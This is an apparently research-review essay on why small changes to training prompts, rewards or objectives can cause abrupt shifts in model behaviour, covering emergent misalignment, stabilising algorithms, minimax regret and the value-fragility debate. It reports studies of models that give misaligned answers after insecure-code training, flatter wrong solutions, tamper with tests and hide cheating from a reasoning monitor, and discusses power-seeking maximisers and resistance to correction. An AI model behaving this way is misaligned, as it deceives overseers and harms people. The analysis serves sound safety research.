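In some experiments, the wording of the training prompts changes what a model learns from the same answers. Betley and colleagues also trained models on a version of their data in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The assistant's answers were the same as in the original data, but the models did not become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with seven seeds for GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they presented the questions as material for a class, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. For models trained on secure code, the rate stayed near zero with both kinds of question. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the classroom questions.

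This change in training was not small. It gave every request in the data an innocent explanation, which removes much of the reason to conclude that the assistant is malicious.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed much less. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a solution and the model praised it before working through the problem. The user was always right in training, so checking the solution and simply agreeing fit the examples equally well. Without any special instruction, the model learned to agree even with wrong solutions.

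The researchers reduced this habit by asking for the habit during training and leaving the request out afterwards. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. The results were averages over at least five runs, so this is one of the better examples of a small edit with a large effect.

Still, a one-word edit can have a large effect on a language model. Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction usually worked better if it made the original model show the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training. The correlation was 0.57 for the arithmetic problems and as high as 0.90 in another task. It would therefore be better to measure the edit's size by how much it changes the original model's answers. Even then, two wordings give only two data points, which cannot show whether the effect appears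 suddenly between them.

The method can also leave the unwanted behaviour easy to trigger. In *Inoculation Prompting*, another 2025 paper, Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well without the instruction, but telling them in a prompt that they write insecure code brought back some of the broad misbehaviour, as did telling them that they write secure code.

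The random seed used in training can affect a model's behaviour as much as the wording of its instructions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data, which combined 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. All the examples carried the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They excluded one model in which the method had failed. Without an instruction, the other nine almost never gave their name as Hitler. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never did so and others did so up to 90% of the time.

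Training with a different instruction, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, suppressed the behaviour in every run. The behaviour returned only when the researchers used a very similar instruction. Comparing one model from each group could have shown a large difference or none, depending on the seeds.

### Apparent jumps from measurement

Reports that models suddenly become misaligned or recover may also reflect how researchers build their data and score the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice greatly increased misaligned answers. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to undo this increase, and the model stayed well behaved after further training on the risky advice.

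The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. The forty examples, which had seemed a tiny change, had also changed the length of the answers the model was learning to give. Rao and colleagues also found that a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently coincide with a change in behaviour.

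Scoring can make a gradual change look sudden. Like earlier researchers, Rao and colleagues had another language model rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30. If every answer's score fell slowly from 35 to 25, the misalignment rate would jump from 0% to 100% as the scores passed 30. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate shifts substantially when researchers score identical answers with a different judge or threshold. The average score is a useful check because it would show the slow decline.

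### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies shows a trained agent changing its behaviour abruptly after a measured, very small change in its reward. An experiment to test for this would change the reward in graded steps and train many models at each step.

Suppose researchers have an old safety reward model, R₀, and a slightly modified one, R₁. They could train a fairly small language model on the blend

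R₀ + t(R₁ − R₀),

with t set to 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The size of the reward change is then t times the difference between the two reward models. They should measure this difference on answers from all the trained models as well as on ordinary ones, since a large error can hide in answers that the original model rarely gives. They should also score every trained model with both R₀ and R₁, to see whether models that behave differently are nearly tied.

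Telling a real change in behaviour from chance requires many seeds. If half of all runs end in each of two behaviours whatever the reward, one run at each of two settings will show a difference half the time. With three runs at each setting, the two groups will still separate completely by chance about 3% of the time. Twenty runs per setting, or 120 in all, would give a good chance of detecting a shift of about 45 percentage points in the share of runs that end in one behaviour. Detecting a shift of 5 points would take about 1,600 runs per setting.

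The researchers should report every run, because an average can hide two clusters. If the reward has two separate peaks, the runs should form two clusters. As t increases, each cluster should barely move, but the share of runs in each should change. If the change is abrupt, these shares should shift sharply over a narrow range of t, by more than they differ between two batches of runs with the same t.

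Training models at t = 1 and then continuing their training at t = 0 would also help. If they keep their new behaviour while most fresh runs at t = 0 show the old one, the two behaviours are probably separate peaks, and the result depends on the order of training. If all the runs form one cluster that moves steadily as t increases, the behaviour is changing gradually, even if the total change is large.

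## What prevents such jumps, and what does it cost?

The policy jumps because the optimiser always takes the highest-scoring option, however small its lead. Designers can replace this rule with one that responds gradually to the scores. They can also look for an option that does reasonably well under every plausible objective, or check whether the leading options are nearly tied and, if so, ask people to choose. Some of these methods keep the choice from changing, while others limit the loss.

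### Choosing at random

Suppose two options score J₁ and J₂, and write d for J₁ − J₂. An optimiser that picks the first with probability p scores pJ₁ + (1 − p)J₂ on average. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomness, τH(p), where

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H is the entropy, which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when p is one half. The temperature τ sets the weight of the bonus. The total is highest where its slope in p is zero:

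d − τ ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0, and therefore p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope is p(1 − p)/τ, which reaches its maximum of 1/(4τ) at a tie. If the farmer with two crops uses this rule with a temperature of $1 a hectare, overestimating the price of lime no longer causes a sudden switch at 37 cents. Each extra cent takes 2.68 cents off the apparent profit from liming, so it lowers the chance of liming by at most 0.7 percentage points.

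The drawback is that the optimiser sometimes picks an option that scores lower. If the first option is better by d, the average shortfall is d/(1 + e^(d/τ)). This peaks at about 0.28τ, when d is about 1.28τ. At larger gaps a wrong choice loses more, but the optimiser rarely makes one. Doubling τ halves the steepest slope and doubles the largest shortfall.

With k options, the average shortfall is at most τ ln k. The optimiser could put all its probability on the best option, so the value it loses by spreading probability is at most the entropy bonus it gains. That bonus is τ times the entropy, which is at most ln k. For a million options, the limit is about 13.8τ.

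Xu proves a version of this result for agents that make a series of decisions and receive an entropy bonus at every step. If no reward changes by more than ε, the probability of any action in any state changes by at most

ε / (2τ(1 − γ)).

For two actions, the formula multiplies two limits derived above. Each Q* value, which now includes later entropy bonuses, changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the difference between two of them changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/(4τ). With γ = 0.99, τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, no probability changes by more than 5 percentage points. With τ = 0.01, the limit is 500 points, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 100.

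The limit applies to each state separately, and small changes can add up over a long text. If the probabilities for each token shift by a tenth of a percentage point, two versions of a 1,000-token answer can differ in at least one token up to 63% of the time. Xu also acknowledges that the policy becomes less decisive. The policy gives some probability to flawed actions that score almost as well as the best one, such as fabricating content when the reward does not penalise it enough.

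Developers of language models more often penalise departures from the original model than reward randomness. Xu describes this penalty as a tie-breaker, because among equally good policies it favours the one closest to the original model. If the penalty has weight τ and one answer's reward exceeds another's by d, the odds of choosing the first over the second are their original odds multiplied by e^(d/τ). Compared with a reward for randomness of the same weight, this shifts the midpoint of the probability curve but doesn't make the curve steeper. An answer that was originally a thousand times less likely than its rival needs a reward about 6.9τ higher for the two to become equally likely.

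### Where smoothing falls short

A lottery between the clean and turbid policies lets their probabilities change smoothly with the planner's estimate of c, but the lake still ends up either clean or turbid. At the switch point of the lake with b = 0.6, both policies give welfare of −2.337, so the planner gets the same welfare whichever is drawn. A compromise loading of 0.2 gives a turbid lake and welfare of −2.406, which is worse than either policy.

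Randomizing can even cause extra policy changes. If the planner tosses the coin again every year, the policy will change in about half of the years although the objective stays the same.

When there are many options, smoothing also favours broad peaks. Entropy regularisation gives each option a probability proportional to e^(J/τ), so a peak's share depends on its height and on how many options lie near its top. For a rounded peak of height h and curvature m, the share is roughly proportional to e^(h/τ)/√m. A second peak with a hundredth of the curvature is ten times as wide, so it gets more of the probability unless the narrow peak is higher by at least τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ. If the curvatures differ by the same factor in each of n dimensions, the narrow peak must be higher by about 2.3nτ.

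Favoring broad peaks can be an advantage, since they tolerate small mistakes in carrying out the plan. But a peak may be broad only because there are many ways to do the same thing. If an assistant can phrase a false answer in 1,000 ways and the true one in only one, the true answer must score 6.9τ higher than each false one to be as likely as all of them together.

The transition also becomes sharper when many decisions depend on one comparison. Suppose the delivery robot must stay on whichever route it picks, the northern route looks better by 0.001 per step, and τ is 0.1.

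| Discount factor γ | Total lead of the northern route | Chance of going north |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 52.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 73.1% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 99.995% |

If the southern route leads by the same amount, the chances are reversed. With γ = 0.999, a change of 0.002 in the reward per step therefore takes the robot from almost certainly going north to almost certainly going south. A planner who makes a single decision for 1,000 similar lakes has the same problem, because a tiny lead at each lake is multiplied by 1,000. Raising τ in proportion makes the transition gradual again, but it raises the possible shortfall by the same factor. Drawing a policy separately for each lake avoids the problem. With a lead of 0.01 at each lake and τ = 0.1, about 525 of the 1,000 lakes would get the better policy, and that number would change gradually with the lead.

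Smoothing helps little when the objective is badly wrong. In the coding example, where tampering with the tests scored 1 and honest work scored 0.6, a model with τ = 0.1 would still tamper 98% of the time.

### Algorithms with stable outputs

Computer scientists have asked how stable an algorithm's output can be if it must also be nearly optimal. Kumabe and Yoshida (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems*, consider two separate roads of almost equal length between the same two places. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, switches from one road to the other when a slight delay makes the first longer than the second.

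Kumabe and Yoshida measure stability by the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input. Here the input is the length of every road, and the change in the output is the total length of the roads that are on one trip but not the other. A deterministic algorithm that guarantees a trip within any fixed multiple of the shortest cannot have a finite Lipschitz constant. As the lengths change gradually, it must at some point switch from one road to the other, and an arbitrarily small change is enough to cause the switch. They therefore use randomized algorithms, and compare the distributions of trips before and after the change by matching them up so that the trips differ as little as possible on average.

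Suppose two roads are each about 100 km long. A driver draws a number u uniformly at random between −10 and 10 and takes the second road if its length minus the first road's length, in kilometres, is less than u. Lengthening the second road by 1 km then changes the decision with a probability of at most 5%. When the decision changes, the route changes by about 200 km, with 100 km dropped and 100 km added. The average change is therefore at most about 10 km per kilometre of lengthening. The driver never travels more than 10 km further than necessary, and the average excess is at most 1.25 km. If the driver tolerates an excess of only 1 km, the average change can rise to about 100 km per kilometre. This ratio is about 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated excess as a fraction of the trip.

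If the driver drew a new u every morning, the route could change even when the roads had not. Kumabe and Yoshida therefore also study shared randomness, in which the algorithm draws its random numbers once and reuses them. The driver's route still switches abruptly at one particular difference in length, but that threshold is random, so any given small change is unlikely to cross it.

For whole networks, their algorithm replaces each road with a chain of short links whose number is partly random. It then picks a random crossing roughly halfway along a nearly shortest route and does the same for each half. The trip is at most 1 + ε times as long as the shortest, and the Lipschitz constant is at most proportional to (log n)³/ε, where n is the number of crossings. They prove that no algorithm with the same accuracy can have a constant below some multiple of 1/ε. For a million crossings, the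 extra factor of (log n)³ is about 2,600, so the guarantee is of little use for short trips.

The loss in solution quality from requiring stability varies widely between problems. Kumabe and Yoshida (2024), in *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Covering Problems*, consider a town that wants a camera at one or both ends of every street, at the lowest total cost. Any method that always finds the cheapest plan has a Lipschitz constant at least proportional to the number of crossings. Their method has a constant of at most 4, and its plan costs at most twice the minimum. Computer scientists suspect that no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than twice the minimum, so a town that relies on fast algorithms can choose the stable one without weakening its guarantee. A town able to compute the cheapest plan might pay up to twice as much for a stable one.

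Gima, Kumabe and Yoshida (2025), in *Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity*, cover a large family of problems on networks that resemble trees. Their algorithm builds a solution from smaller parts. At each step it picks between candidates with probabilities proportional to an exponential of their value, the same rule that gave the logistic curve. It comes as close to optimal as desired, and its Lipschitz constant grows only as a power of log n. For some problems on general networks, every sufficiently accurate algorithm has a Lipschitz constant that grows as a power of n.

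Another approach adds curvature. Liu, Velegkas and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise Lipschitz Continuous Graph Algorithms via Proximal Gradient Trajectory Analysis*, allow fractional answers to a yes-or-no problem and add a curved penalty that gives it a single optimum. As with the lime, more curvature means that the optimum moves less. The algorithm then randomly rounds the fractions to yes or no. For the problem of separating two parts of a network while cutting as little as possible, they prove that no algorithm with comparable accuracy is more stable by more than a constant factor. They also point out that an algorithm that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, but its answer is often poor.

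Accepting a worse solution does not always make an algorithm stable. *Sensitivity and Locality Lower Bounds via Low-Soundness Label Cover* (Fleming, Hopkins and Yoshida, 2026) studies a problem equivalent to installing monitoring software on as few computers as possible, so that every computer either has it or is directly connected to one that does. If an algorithm may use slightly more than ln Δ times the minimum number of installations, where Δ is the largest number of connections any computer may have, it can be stable enough that adding or removing one connection changes a number of installations that does not depend on the network's size. If the algorithm must use slightly less than ln Δ times the minimum, and Δ is large, then adding or removing some single connection changes a number of installations that grows as a power of the network's size. With Δ = 1,000, ln Δ is about 6.9, so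 the stable algorithm may use about seven times as many installations as necessary.

These limits hold even with unlimited computing time and randomness. *Sensitivity Lower Bounds via Locally Testable Codes* (2026) proves similar limits for algorithms that try to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Its results also cover the average effect of deleting a random constraint, so the instability is not confined to a few carefully chosen edits.

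A simpler rule is to keep the old solution until it is clearly out of date. The driver might stay on the current road until the other is 10 km shorter, which prevents switching back and forth when the lengths fluctuate by a few kilometres. *A Framework for Algorithm Stability* (Meulemans, Speckmann and colleagues, 2017) analyses this rule for the shortest network connecting a set of moving points. The rule keeps the old network as long as moving the points by at most k would make it optimal. For points that follow smooth paths of limited complexity, doubling k halves the paper's upper limit on the number of changes. Meulemans and colleagues note that the rule limits how often the solution changes, but not how much it changes each time. The rule also makes the choice depend on history, as with the hill-climber that stays on its old peak.

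### Choosing for robustness

Instead of stabilising the choice, a planner can look for one that is never far from the best under any plausible objective. The regret of an option x under an objective J is the amount by which it falls short of the best option,

regret(x, J) = max J(z) − J(x),

where the maximum is over all options z. Minimax regret finds the largest regret of each option over the whole set of plausible objectives, and picks the option for which this figure is smallest. As Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain, the result comes with a guarantee. If the largest regret of the chosen option is r, no other option can beat it by more than r under any objective in the set.

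Suppose the lake planner's best guess for the weight c is 0.36, but any value from 0.34 to 0.44 is plausible. At 0.36, the turbid lake is slightly better. The table gives the regret of the two plans, again with b = 0.6.

| Plan | Regret if c = 0.34 | Regret if c = 0.36 | Regret if c = 0.44 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lake, loading 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.080 |
| Turbid lake, loading 0.308 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

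For a fixed loading, welfare is a linear function of c, so the largest regret is always at one end of the range. The clean lake has the smallest maximum regret. Choosing it probably lowers welfare by 0.018, but it avoids a possible loss of 0.225. An intermediate loading of 0.2 does not help, because its maximum regret is 0.22.

*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) notes that the minimax-regret policy is often random when randomization is allowed. Here a lottery that picks the clean lake 74% of the time has a largest average regret of about 0.059, compared with 0.080 for always picking it. This guarantee applies to the average over draws, so it may matter little to people who live beside a single lake.

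Minimax regret does not prevent jumps. A small change in the upper limit of the plausible range for c, rather than in the best guess, can now switch the policy. The clean lake has the smaller maximum regret when the upper limit is 0.40, but the turbid lake would have it if the planner learned that c could not exceed 0.39.

Maximin, a more familiar cautious rule, picks the option with the highest worst-case value, but it can be too cautious. Suppose one plan is worth 100 under one plausible objective and 10 under the other, while a second plan is worth 11 under both. Maximin picks the second plan, which is worth 1 point more than the first under one objective but 89 points less under the other. Minimax regret picks the first plan because it can fall short of the better plan by at most 1 point, while the second can fall short by 89.

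The guarantee holds only if the set of objectives includes the true one, but when the set is too broad, no option does well on every objective in it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with two states, where the reward may be for being in either one. With no discounting, an agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable reward whichever objective is true. Computing the best option can also be slow. Regan and Boutilier could do it exactly only for small problems, although a faster approximation came within 10% on average.

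*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that training an agent with entropy regularisation approximately maximises its worst-case reward over a certain set of reward functions. On ten small test problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions, this method came closer to the best possible worst-case reward than two simpler methods. Choosing actions uniformly at random achieved 0.60 of that best reward, and optimising the lowest reward for each action achieved 0.56.

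Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied minimax regret to the mouse that learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese, changing the training mazes rather than the objective. A second program looks for mazes where the mouse has high regret, meaning that it earns much less reward than it could. A mouse that ignores the cheese therefore soon trains mostly in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. In theory, a mouse whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible reward in any mixture of the available mazes, however rare those with the cheese outside the corner were at first. In practice, the method reduced misgeneralisation but did not always eliminate it. The method also depends on the reward being correct in those rare mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that designers may get the reward wrong in rare situations.

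### Finding the near-tie and asking people

An optimiser normally reports a single best option, which hides any near-tie. Reporting the close alternatives as well, as some energy planners already do, fixes this. If no score is wrong by more than δ, the options scoring within 2δ of the top must include the truly best one, for the same reason that the loss is at most 2δ.

The designer can take the top option if the options on the list are all similar. But if some differ in kind, such as a clean lake and a turbid one, the scores are not enough to decide between them, and someone has to choose.

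Asking also tests the objective itself. For two options A and B, the misspecification satisfies

e(A) − e(B) = [J(A) − J(B)] − [W(A) − W(B)].

When the scores nearly tie, the first bracket is close to zero, so any strong and well-informed preference between A and B is almost entirely due to something the objective gets wrong. The fuel company's two delivery plans differed by 80 cents in cost. A manager who saw both listed, one sending most of the fuel to the city and the other to the village, would probably ask who needed it more. The answer would reveal the missing value, a difference of $6,400 between the plans, before the company delivered anything. If people are nearly indifferent, the choice matters little and they have lost only the time it took to ask.

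People can give useful information without specifying a whole objective. Regan and Boutilier's program asks whether a particular reward exceeds a certain amount. It picks rewards that are still uncertain and that matter a lot to the current policy or its strongest rival. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it needed on average fewer than 100 questions to find a provably optimal policy, and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. About 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, because most of it had no bearing on the choice of policy. In a model of computer servers with 900 state-action pairs, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which concerned only 12% of the pairs.

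However, the simulated users always answered correctly, and real people can misjudge what they see. Xu cites a study in which training on human feedback raised a model's performance, as judged by human evaluators, by 9.4 points while its true performance fell by 1.8. People who compare a persuasive false answer with a careful true one may therefore confirm the error unless they have the time and means to check.

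The list can also fail. If the designer estimates δ from ordinary data, the estimate may be far too small for unusual options, and the search may miss some alternatives. Correcting the objective after people answer can also send the optimiser to an option that was not on the list. In the OpenAI coding experiment, researchers penalised the model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model then passed the tests honestly more often, but it still cheated sometimes, and the monitor almost never caught it. The designer should therefore draw up a new list after each correction.

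### When is stability worth its price?

The table compares the methods by what they do to the choice and to the loss.

| Method | Movement of the choice | Loss | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy regularisation | Probabilities change smoothly, but single draws can differ | Usually slightly higher | Up to 0.28τ with two options |
| Lipschitz algorithms | Small on average | Higher, within a set limit | The permitted excess ε or more |
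| Keeping the old solution | Less frequent, but just as large | Higher, within a set margin | Missed improvements |
| Minimax regret | Can still jump | Limited over the plausible set | A lower score at the best guess |
| Listing and asking | Can still jump | Lower if people judge well | People's time |

Methods that limit movement in the policy generally accept a somewhat worse option. If errors are equally likely to favour either option, sometimes choosing the lower-scoring one at random reduces welfare on average, because the higher-scoring one is still better on average. Random choice can reduce the loss when someone may have chosen the errors to do harm, or when the planner cares about the worst case, as in the lottery over the lake.

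The jump from one crop to the other cost the farmer $1 a hectare. A random rule with a temperature of $10 would make the choice very stable, but its average cost could reach $2.80, so the farmer would do better to accept the jump.

Changing policy can itself do harm, however. Kumabe and Yoshida mention the expense of reallocating resources, the loss of users' trust and the danger of inconsistent decisions in medicine. These losses are part of true welfare, so the simplest remedy is to include them in the objective. If new machinery for the other crop would cost the farmer $3 a hectare each year, the farmer should keep the present crop until the other looks more than $3 better. The farmer would still switch after the $2 mistake about the price of lime, which makes the acid-tolerant crop look $4.30 better, but not after a $1 mistake, which makes it look only about $1.65 better.

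## Does this show that human values are fragile?

Some AI researchers believe that a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong account of human values would produce a future with almost no value. In the best-known statement of this idea, the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

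One of the essay's examples is a mind with almost all human values except boredom, which finds a single excellent experience and repeats it forever. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether those feelings correspond to anything real, so it feels as if it is making discoveries when it isn't. Yudkowsky allows that not every such omission would destroy all value, but thinks more than one would.

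The post *Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema* argues that almost no function short enough to use reaches its maximum in a world with human civilisation. Suppose the objective is the probability that a glass is full of water. Pouring the water might make this 99.9%. Taking over the galaxy and building a vast structure to protect the glass might add most of the remaining 0.1%, so a maximiser that could do this would do it. The two plans nearly tie on the objective, as the fuel company's delivery plans did, but their true values are very different. Limiting the objective to the next five minutes may not help, because the optimiser could still destroy everything nearby that might interfere. A longer objective is harder to check, and one mistake in it can be enough to make a disastrous plan optimal.

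In the comments on the post, one reader objects that today's civilisation is not the best possible world, so a perfect account of human values would probably not put it at the maximum either. The post's author concedes that many maxima are out of reach, and that the danger comes from bad, high-scoring outcomes that the AI can bring about.

### Fragility as a measure of sensitivity

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that the errors would be so damaging. In the usual examples, someone writes down a list of values and forgets one, which is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. But a system that learns from pictures generates faces that usually look like faces. Learned values might likewise be slightly wrong in many ways without missing anything essential.

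Grace also questions the assumption that one AI suddenly takes over with its values fixed. If AI gains influence slowly and people can keep modifying it, the outcome depends on how strongly its errors push the world in a bad direction and how fast people correct them. Corporations and political processes already pursue goals that differ from most people's, while laws and social pressure restrain them. Grace finds the present balance fairly alarming, but doesn't find it obvious that imperfect AI would make it worse.

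Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, replied that the two sides were often discussing different claims. Fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when something at the start changes, so it depends on what changes and on the process that follows. The same flawed account of human values may be disastrous in an AI that maximises it with unlimited power, but fairly harmless in one that settles for moderately good options. Turner adds that Yudkowsky's claim is about whatever shapes the future, and does not assume that anyone will build a maximiser. The claim also needs a reason why a future that nobody optimised for human values would be nearly worthless. Turner suggests that a good future takes resources, and that agents with most other goals would have a better use for them.

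Another participant in the discussion wanted to set aside the process and ask which measure of distance between two accounts of value makes small errors harmful. Two accounts that seem similar to people might be far apart in an AI's internal representation. They sketched a model in which the curvature of value around the best outcome shows which changes matter most. This is the single-peak analysis in many dimensions, so it does not account for a distant second peak.

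### What the strong claim requires

Near-ties alone don't support Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the loss from a jump is at most twice the uniform error. If a worthless future has a value of 0 and the best one a value of 1, the optimiser can choose the worthless one only if the objective is wrong by at least 0.5 about one of them.

An error that large can come from a small change to the objective's description. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a note from the research group Dovetail, points out that putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values barely changes the description but leads to the worst possible outcome. If values run from −1 to 1, the minus sign makes the objective wrong by 2, the largest possible error, about both the best and the worst outcomes. Similarly, forgetting boredom omits only one item from a long list but makes the objective badly wrong about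 endless repetition.

Grace's example of learned faces concerns accuracy on ordinary cases, but an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest. When researchers adjust an image to maximise the response of part of an image-recognition network, with no other constraint, they usually get meaningless patterns, not a recognisable object. A network can therefore be reliable on photographs and badly wrong about the images such a search finds.

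Some of Grace's defenders expect richer training data to give AI systems concepts much closer to human ones. Their critics reply that nobody could verify this for something as poorly understood as human values. The two sides disagree partly about the standard of evidence, because the defenders are predicting what will probably happen and the critics want a guarantee.

The Dovetail note accepts that small changes usually have small effects, and gives the example of a convex loss function, the equivalent of a single dome. It expresses the belief that a non-trivial fraction of the approximate values an AI might really acquire would lead to catastrophe under plausible amounts of optimisation, and that another non-trivial fraction would lead to a good outcome. It doesn't estimate either fraction.

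### Proofs that catastrophic objectives exist

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers could rule out catastrophe by testing an AI's objective before deployment. It calls an objective catastrophic if every method of optimising it, pushed to the limit, drives true welfare to its lowest possible value.

The model has a finite number of states of the world, each with a value between 0 and 1. An objective passes the test if it disagrees with true welfare in at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose that true welfare varies between states but never reaches 1. If the test allows even one disagreement, a catastrophic objective can pass by giving the worst state a value of 1 and being right about all the others.

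In their example, an AI controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. An objective that assigns 1.0 to the crash is wrong about only one setting, but an AI that maximizes it would choose the crash.

The test is easier to pass safely if some states are perfect, with a value of 1, and true welfare takes at least three values. A catastrophic objective must then be wrong about every perfect state as well as about a terrible one, because otherwise an optimiser could choose a perfect state. If 1,000 of a million states are perfect, a catastrophic objective contains at least 1,001 errors.

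When the states form a continuous range, such as the points in an n-dimensional cube, no test of this kind is strict enough. Cross and colleagues assume that true welfare and the objective are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. The test samples states from a distribution with a probability density, which rules out testing one chosen state repeatedly. An objective passes if the probability that it differs from true welfare by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic objective passes. Roughly, it matches true welfare except for a thin spike at the worst state.

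The proof works only if the spike can be as steep as necessary. Suppose neither function can have a slope above 5, and the test samples evenly. The objective is wrong by 1 at the top of the spike, and this error shrinks by at most 10 per unit of distance, so it stays above 0.1 for a distance of 0.09 in every direction. In one dimension, a spike away from the edges therefore covers at least 18% of the range, and even a loose test would detect it. In ten dimensions, the same distance may cover only about one part in eleven billion. Smoothness is therefore a good safeguard for a planner choosing an amount of lime, but offers little protection when an AI's plans have many parts.

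In a third model, the objective includes everything that people value but trades the values off at the wrong rates. The attainable combinations of values must be bounded, and the objective and true welfare must both be continuous and increase with every value. A state is efficient if no value can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that optimizing some objective of this kind will bring true welfare down to a given level or below if and only if true welfare is that low in some efficient state.

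In the earlier content recommender example, with four values and a best total of 20, the worst efficient state puts everything into one value, for a total of 10. Wrong trade-offs can therefore lose up to half of the best total. But giving one value twice its proper weight reduces the total only to 18.9, and a 10% error in the weight reduces it only to 19.98. Leaving a value out is a far more serious mistake here than getting its weight slightly wrong.

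These theorems show that catastrophic objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues emphasise. They describe the objective with the spike as not particularly natural. To estimate the danger, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible objective. They consider a preference for simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

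### When random errors cancel the gains

Kwa and colleagues, who showed that heavy-tailed errors can defeat a common training penalty, also studied a simpler kind of optimisation. The optimiser picks at random among all options whose score, V + X, is above a threshold t, where V is true welfare and X is the error. A higher threshold means stronger optimisation. They proved two opposite results, both assuming that V and X are independent.

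In the first, as t rises, the average true welfare of the chosen option approaches that of an option picked at random. This requires V to have a finite average and X to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It also requires very large values of V to be much rarer than equally large errors, by a factor that grows faster than t.

Suppose the true value V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. One option in a thousand has an error above 10, but fewer than one in 10²³ have a true value above 10. Almost every option that scores above 10 therefore does so because of a large error.

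In the second result, average true welfare grows without limit as t rises. V must again have a finite average, and it must have no upper limit. The errors must be light-tailed enough that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, approaches zero as t grows. Normally distributed errors satisfy this.

Even the first result is much milder than Yudkowsky's claim, because the optimiser does no worse than a random choice. People lose only the improvement they hoped for if a random option is an ordinary chatbot answer, but they may lose nearly everything if it is a random rearrangement of the world.

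Without independence, light tails are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is again normal, but the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of V. High scores still come almost entirely from ordinary options with large errors, so the true welfare of the chosen options stops growing. (Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0. It is actually 1, because options with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold.)

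Real errors probably depend on true welfare. In earlier experiments, optimising hard against small reward models made true performance worse, which independent, light-tailed errors would not do. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that one reward model might greatly overrate. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the original language model's answers. That is not an extreme error, but they can't rule one out because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

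### Where to stop optimising

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers need a limit on optimisation because nobody can calculate in advance when it will start to do harm. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because model capacity, data and computing time are all limited. The objective also misses part of what the developers want. Whether further optimisation helps or harms then depends on the tails of the distributions of the error and the true goal, and nobody can work those out without a formula for that goal. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

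They think it plausible that general-purpose AI would cause harm by default, though the theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. They also expect such an AI to resist correction, which also assumes that avoiding shutdown and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal.

The railway example shows why the breaking point is hard to predict. Suppose the crash has a starting probability of one in a million and the other three settings share the rest equally. As in the earlier model of training, an optimiser of power k weights each setting's starting probability by e^(kJ), where J is the setting's value under the flawed objective.

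| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Average true welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.873 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.900 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.844 |
| 150 | 91% | 0.083 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Someone who measured true welfare up to k = 50 would see only improvement, but the crash becomes more likely than the best setting at k ≈ 127. If the crash's probability had started at one in a billion, this crossover would happen at k ≈ 196, and the results up to k = 50 would look almost the same.

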